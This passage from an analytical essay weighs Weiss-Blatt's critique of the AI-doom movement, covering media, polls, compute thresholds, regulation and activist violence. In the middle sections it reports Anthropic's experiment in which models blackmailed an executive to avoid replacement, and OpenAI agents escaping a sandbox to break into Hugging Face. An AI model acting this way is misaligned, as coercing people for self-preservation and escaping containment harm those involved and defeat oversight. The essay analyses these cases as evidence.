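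By 2026 the effort had spread to influencers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley run by the Frame Fellowship, a programme for online creators. People who normally made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on how to explain that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. Reletter lists a 2026 issue of Weiss-Blatt's newsletter in which she reviews ten studies of AI in the media and argues that they miss this organised work with creators.

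She has a point, because a study that counts newspaper articles will not find a sponsored video. The studies of news coverage are also limited because most of them cover the years before the boom in generative AI, as the Reuters Institute notes. It adds that early work on British headlines since then found them swinging between promise and imminent danger. Weiss-Blatt herself reported in March 2023 that the news most often presented AI as a helping hand, as social progress, or as Frankenstein's monster, and the first two of these are favourable.

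### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks prominent people in AI whether the world will be safe for his child. In her review, Weiss-Blatt accuses the film of false balance for treating Yudkowsky as the equal of Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist. She says it makes its guests look moderate by leaving out their more radical proposals, such as Connor Leahy's call for a 20-year pause in AI development. She also reports that the producers chose the subject after Harris approached them and they watched *The AI Dilemma*, and that the film ends with Harris's call to action.

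Viewers would benefit from knowing all of this about Harris and Leahy. But a film creates false balance only if the evidence strongly favours one side, and Roher set out to ask whether it does. One of the reviewers Weiss-Blatt quotes also objected that the film's optimists went unchallenged too, and compared its first half to "an overlong advertisement for the technology".

Her fact-checks of the film vary in quality. The best concerns journalist Karen Hao's warning that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Hao had to correct a key figure in her own book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. A weaker one concerns Leahy's remark that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt answers with a long list of laws that already apply to AI, including those on consumer protection, discrimination and privacy. The list is a good reply to anyone who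 thinks AI is above the law, but most of these laws govern how people use AI, and Leahy was talking about how companies build it.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

Her most important objection to the film is about an experiment by Anthropic. The company gave its model Claude access to the emails of a fictional business. Claude could learn from them that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair unless he changed his mind. Other companies' models did the same when Anthropic tested them, and *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported the highest figure. In the film, Roher asks whether anybody taught the model to do this. Jeffrey Ladish, of the group Palisade Research, replies that "it learned to do that on its own".

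Weiss-Blatt calls this misleading because the researchers put the model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before they got the result. Both points are correct. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?*, an online discussion, quotes Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, as openly saying that he had iterated "hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". Anthropic was also open about designing the scenario so that "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement", according to a passage quoted in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*.

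The 96 per cent figure therefore does not show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The researchers searched for a situation that produced blackmail and then measured how often models resorted to it there, much as engineers crash a car on purpose to see what breaks.

But Weiss-Blatt goes too far when she says the researchers "explicitly ensured" that blackmail would be the default. They built the dilemma and supplied the compromising emails, but they did not tell the model to use them, and it could have accepted its replacement. Lynch also said he was shocked when prompts developed for Claude produced blackmail in every other leading model. If the result came only from endlessly adjusting the prompts to one model, it should have disappeared when the researchers tried them on others. Lynch identified two causes, each sufficient on its own: a conflict between the model's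 goals and its developers', and a threat to replace the model or reduce its autonomy.

Ladish's answer needs correcting too. Nobody deliberately taught Claude to blackmail, but Anthropic later traced the behaviour partly to training data that included many stories about evil machines that fight to survive. Anthropic then eliminated the blackmail by training Claude on the company's written principles for it and on stories about well-behaved AI.

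Other critics question the motive for such experiments. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026) argues that AI safety researchers have to find signs of danger to keep their funding and get into the newspapers, just as doctoral students have to find a significant correlation. The incentive is real and gives outsiders a good reason to repeat the experiments, but it is less helpful for explaining events that embarrass the company responsible.

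### The break-in at Hugging Face

One such event took place in July 2026, three months after Weiss-Blatt's film review quoted a writer who said that people predicting extinction had stopped noticing "they have no evidence". During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where people share AI models. According to Fortune (2026), two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to keep them away from outside systems.

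The same month, according to Fortune, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

The break-in is hard to dismiss on the grounds used against the blackmail experiment. The agents were taking a test, but they attacked a real outside company, which nobody had arranged for them to do. People worried about extinction have said for years that AI systems may break out of the limits set for them and that their developers may not stop them in time. The incident supports both claims, so after July 2026 it is no longer fair to say there is "no evidence" for them.

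The break-in is much weaker evidence about extinction itself. An AI system can break into a company's computers without aiming to harm people or stay in control. The argument from this event to human extinction also depends on far more capable systems, goals that last beyond a single test, and repeated failures by people to regain control. The break-in makes the first steps of that argument more believable but doesn't settle the later ones.

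### Did the warnings frighten the public?

David Sacks, the White House adviser who cited Weiss-Blatt's research, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. He pointed to polls in which people in China were much more optimistic about the technology than Americans. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including recent economic growth and press freedom, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a few donors. Trippenbach and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their surveys of five Western countries, poorer people were more worried about AI than richer people. The researchers suggest that people who feel the system is failing them see AI as part of that system.

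Adelstein replied to Sacks that most people who fear AI are worried about more familiar harms, and the surveys largely support this claim. In the same five countries, 60 per cent of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, only 9 per cent mentioned AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

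Warnings of extinction also do badly when campaigners test them. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from eighteen, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last.

Weiss-Blatt reached much the same conclusion in a 2026 newsletter issue, *Study: The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings*, which says that years of extinction narratives "failed to resonate". The study she cites is probably a trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On a scale where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. Social Change Lab's funding proposal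 on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes the planned research as "experimental message testing" for AI safety campaigners, the kind of research that Weiss-Blatt attacked in 2023 and apparently relies on here.

This is a problem for her argument. In her review of 2023, she quoted Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours saying that fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate", and presented this as a sign of the movement's power. If the narratives failed to resonate, Wiblin overstated the movement's success, and there was little public panic about extinction for the donors to have caused. Sacks's theory has a bigger problem, because it relies on the least persuasive message in the tests to explain the opinions of a whole country.

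The evidence is consistent with a weaker version of her claim. The British trial measured willingness to act, and people can become more afraid without signing a petition. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes experiments with more than 10,000 people in which stories about AI catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe. But the stories did not reduce concern about present harms, which remained higher. That counts against another of Weiss-Blatt's charges, that talk of extinction distracts people from the real issues.

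It is also unclear whether public fear of AI is rising or falling. The forum post says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation's survey. Trippenbach and Scala, who work at Seismic, cite the same survey as evidence that concern has held steady at around 60 per cent. Neither account shows the sharp rise one would expect from a successful campaign of fear.

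Weiss-Blatt could reply that the campaign was always aimed at politicians. With a team of three, the British advocacy group ControlAI used the extinction message to persuade more than a hundred members of Parliament to publicly support AI safety measures. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, reports less success with a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with its arguments but said she could not act without public support.

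## Her claims about regulation and violence

Weiss-Blatt argues that frightened politicians write bad laws. In her December 2024 review of the year for Techdirt, she described a pattern in which doomers terrify people, the fear builds support for strict rules, and those who listened come to regret it. She blames extreme beliefs, vague drafting and a failure to consider trade-offs. She and her colleagues are more cautious in their paper, where they write that very negative framing "can motivate policymakers to propose and adopt stringent rules" that could stop useful innovation.

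### Compute thresholds

Many of the proposals she attacks rely on a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. Such thresholds appeal to regulators because a company can estimate the number before training starts, and because models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. Weiss-Blatt reports that the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, once proposed a ban on open-source models above 10^23 FLOPs. She writes that Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 for anyone to download, "would have been banned".

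A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the model. The largest version of Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

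6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs

That is more than eight times the limit. The 13-billion-parameter version would also have exceeded it, at about 1.6 × 10^23, but the smallest version, with 7 billion, would have been just under. Llama 2 became a common tool for researchers and small companies, and no catastrophe followed. This is Weiss-Blatt's best example, because a ban at that limit would have blocked the larger versions of a useful model with no visible benefit.

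The other thresholds differ widely, as do the consequences of exceeding them. The table compares them based on her account of the proposals.

| Line (FLOPs) | Proposal or law | What happens above the line | Llama 2 70B as a share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Center for AI Safety | No open release | 840% |
| 10^24 | Connor Leahy | No training at all | 84% |
| 10^25 | International Center for Future Generations, a think tank | No open release | 8.4% |
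| 10^25 | Future of Life Institute | Stringent regulation | 8.4% |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Safety testing and incident reports | 8.4% |
| 10^26 | California's SB 1047 | Safety plans, audits and liability | 0.84% |

Weiss-Blatt presents several of these as attempts to "ban currently existing AI models", which is too strong. A ban on open release would still have let Meta offer Llama 2 as an online service, and the Future of Life Institute asked for regulation, not a ban. One of the harshest plans on her list came from the consultancy Gladstone AI, which suggested jail for people who release models above a threshold without proof of safety. As she notes, the US government funded that report under a $250,000 contract, so it is poor evidence of what the donors wanted.

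She is right that thresholds become outdated. The Future of Life Institute said its threshold would cover fewer than ten systems, but Weiss-Blatt pointed out that tens of models had passed it by December 2025. She quotes the investor Rohit Krishnan, who complained that the danger threshold is "always just a bit higher than where we are today". Thresholds can also miss capable models, because better training methods let smaller models do what once required a large one. Yudkowsky proposes to keep lowering the limit, which would cover more and more ordinary models.

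Defenders of thresholds see them as a first filter that selects a few models for closer inspection and exempts the rest. Weiss-Blatt writes that all the proposals predicted doom above their thresholds, but a threshold can serve as a filter without any such prediction. Many countries require audits of companies above a certain size without assuming that large companies are fraudulent. This defence works for rules that require testing but not for a flat ban, which gives the developer of a harmless model no way to show that it is harmless.

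### SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

SB 1047 was a 2024 bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOPs and $100 million to train, a threshold no publicly known model had yet crossed. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

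Weiss-Blatt says SB 1047's liability provisions alarmed academics and start-ups, who formed a coalition against the bill. Their concern was reasonable, since a company that lets anyone download a model cannot control what people do with their copies. Wiener replied that he was asking for little more than the safety testing leading companies had already promised. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, defended the bill more bluntly to the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2026, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She said that people can go to jail for breaking far smaller rules, such as health codes, while the bill threatened AI companies only with civil liability.

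Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Weiss-Blatt accurately reports that he wanted workable, evidence-based regulation, but she leaves out his objection that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator with the same 10^26 threshold, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California therefore doesn't fit her pattern of fear, strict rules and regret, because the strict bill never became law.

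The EU AI Act fits her argument better, because it became law and its lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, had second thoughts. He said "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high" and worried that companies would find the law too uncertain. Weiss-Blatt also cites Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, but the remark she quotes is about regulation of technology companies in general. She also cites Altman, who said in December 2024 that OpenAI could not yet offer its video generator in Europe, though she concedes in an endnote that he probably also had older privacy and competition laws in mind.

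All three men spoke before August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so they could not have been describing the effects of those duties. The law's origins also complicate her argument. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and most of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Fear of extinction is more relevant to the later rules on general-purpose models, which she says Tegmark successfully lobbied for. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, which supports her view that the EU went too far, but the main proposed delay was to the rules on high-risk uses, which have little to do with extinction.

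### Her forecasts of a backlash

Weiss-Blatt predicted in December 2023 that the donors' campaign "may backfire" in 2024. A year later she judged that the panic had peaked and fallen. She expected the incoming Trump administration to be less receptive to warnings of doom, and she expected an intense fight over state laws. She added that society would eventually have to confront how such an extreme ideology had become so influential.

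Events in 2025 mostly supported her. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The fight over state laws also took place, but her side suffered an important defeat in July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state regulation of AI.

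In 2026 the trend reversed. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter ran headlines saying that Illinois had passed "America's strongest AI safety bill" and that Trump had endorsed a kill switch for AI. Coxon resigned in September and said that almost everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI saw a decent chance that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026) reports that several researchers still at the two companies publicly agreed that they were worried.

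The best evidence that concern surged comes from people who dislike the extinction story and have no reason to exaggerate its success. Merchant, who flatly denies that AI will exterminate humanity, was getting questions about extinction from people who don't usually talk much about AI. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, complained that the anxiety was spreading and that "policymakers who should know better" were falling for it. Marcus (2026), whose question had prompted Weiss-Blatt's list of doomer criteria, wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* after CNN interviewed Coxon. The article accepted Coxon as a witness to what people inside the companies think, but not as an authority on whether they are right. By contrast, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urged readers of The Nation to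 be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

In November the AI Safety Newsletter (2026) reported in a headline that the midterm elections had favoured candidates who back AI regulation. Its publisher, the Center for AI Safety, is an interested party, and voters choose candidates for many reasons. But a backlash as strong as the one Weiss-Blatt hoped for should have hurt those candidates.

Her forecast therefore held for about two years and then failed. Her prediction about what would "eventually" happen has no date, so no event can prove it wrong. Her tone had changed by October 2026, when she published her essay on the doomers' "power grab". In it, she accuses them of turning philosophical thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers, which fits poorly with the idea that they are in retreat.

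The surge also fits poorly with her top-down theory, because it followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents and an employee's resignation. She could reply that years of donor-funded work had prepared the audience. That may be partly true, but it would not explain why the audience responded so much more strongly in 2026 than before.

### Stop AI and the OpenAI lockdown

Weiss-Blatt's most specific warning was about violence. In December 2024 she wrote that some believers were "playing with the idea of killing AI developers". She cited a post by Guido Reichstadter, a cofounder of Stop AI, the volunteer group that had been blockading OpenAI's offices. He had written that if people treated AI developers in proportion to the danger they create, "many would have a bullet put through their head". On Twitter she asked whether Stop AI was creating "the next Unabomber", referring to the American who killed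 three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology.

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alert about Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other cofounder. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers told the police he had threatened to go to the offices and "murder people". Stop AI said he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds, and had renounced nonviolence. It expelled him, alerted the police and warned the major AI companies.

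City Journal reports that Kirchner wanted the money for a weapon, but Stop AI said only that the victim feared he might get one. These remain allegations. Kirchner had not been found by mid-April 2026.

Weiss-Blatt deserves credit for this warning, because she named the group a year in advance and based her concern on its own public statements. But the case doesn't support her argument about donors, because she describes Stop AI as the exception in a well-funded field. Its X account called Habryka of LessWrong a "pro-extinction murderer" and swore at the Center for AI Safety and Weiss-Blatt. By contrast, Goldman reports that the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder.

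### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. No one was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, prosecutors say, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he faces federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm. He has pleaded not guilty to a local charge of attempted murder. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reported that his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

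Weiss-Blatt covered the case in a newsletter issue called *The Firebomber*. She had saved the suspect's messages from PauseAI's Discord server, including one from December 2025 in which he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The day after the attack, she called him "an active PauseAI member" in a post that longform.social reproduces.

PauseAI says the man who attacked Sam Altman's home was never a member. He had joined its public server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. A moderator warned him that such calls would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026). Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told yes, and posted nothing more. The messages on PauseAI's server are weak evidence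 of membership, but they do show that he was paying attention to the group.

He also read beyond the activist groups, so if alarming forecasts helped to radicalise him, some of them came from an AI company. According to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), his manifesto quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describing future AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and referred to Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly.

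Elmore told Shapira that Weiss-Blatt had gone looking for a connection to PauseAI because she hoped to find one. Shapira called this "bad faith". Elmore herself accused Weiss-Blatt of making her a scapegoat. She said she had received frightening comments, and argued that if warnings about AI can inspire violence, so can accusing someone of directing an attack. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that Elmore is "never advocating violence" and accused her only of "raising the stakes about doom".

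The same interview partly supports that milder charge. Elmore compared employees of AI companies to defendants at the Nuremberg trials and said that prison would be just for those who knowingly put the public at such risk. She rejected vigilante justice and said she wanted international courts to decide. A careful listener would take this as a case for new laws, but Weiss-Blatt worries that less careful listeners would not.

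### What the violence can and cannot prove

Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even without calls for violence, and asked how long those "fueling AI panic" expect to avoid responsibility for the results. This is an argument about responsibility. Violence by people who believe a warning does not show that the warning is false. In 1998 radical environmentalists burned down buildings at a Colorado ski resort to protect lynx habitat, and the fire had no bearing on whether the lynx was in danger.

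This is plausible as a claim about probability, because if millions of people hear that everyone is about to die, a few may act on it. But two cases, one of them involving alleged psychosis, cannot show how much the message adds to the risk. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found "no clear trend" of AI-related violence at the time. Such violence also has motives other than fear of extinction. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that, days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre and left a note reading "no data centers".

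Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups. He thinks dismissing their concerns can make violence more likely, and cites the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to them. If he is right, PauseAI's meetings with members of Congress give frightened people an alternative to violence.

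Her argument is strongest against rhetoric that accuses AI companies of intending to kill people. A warning that AI might cause extinction describes a danger that people can respond to through laws and treaties. Stop AI also accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth", and Reichstadter wrote of the company's staff, "These people want to see you dead." Most people believe that force is justified against a murderer. Activists can drop such language without lowering their estimate of the risk, because that estimate does not depend on anyone's intent.
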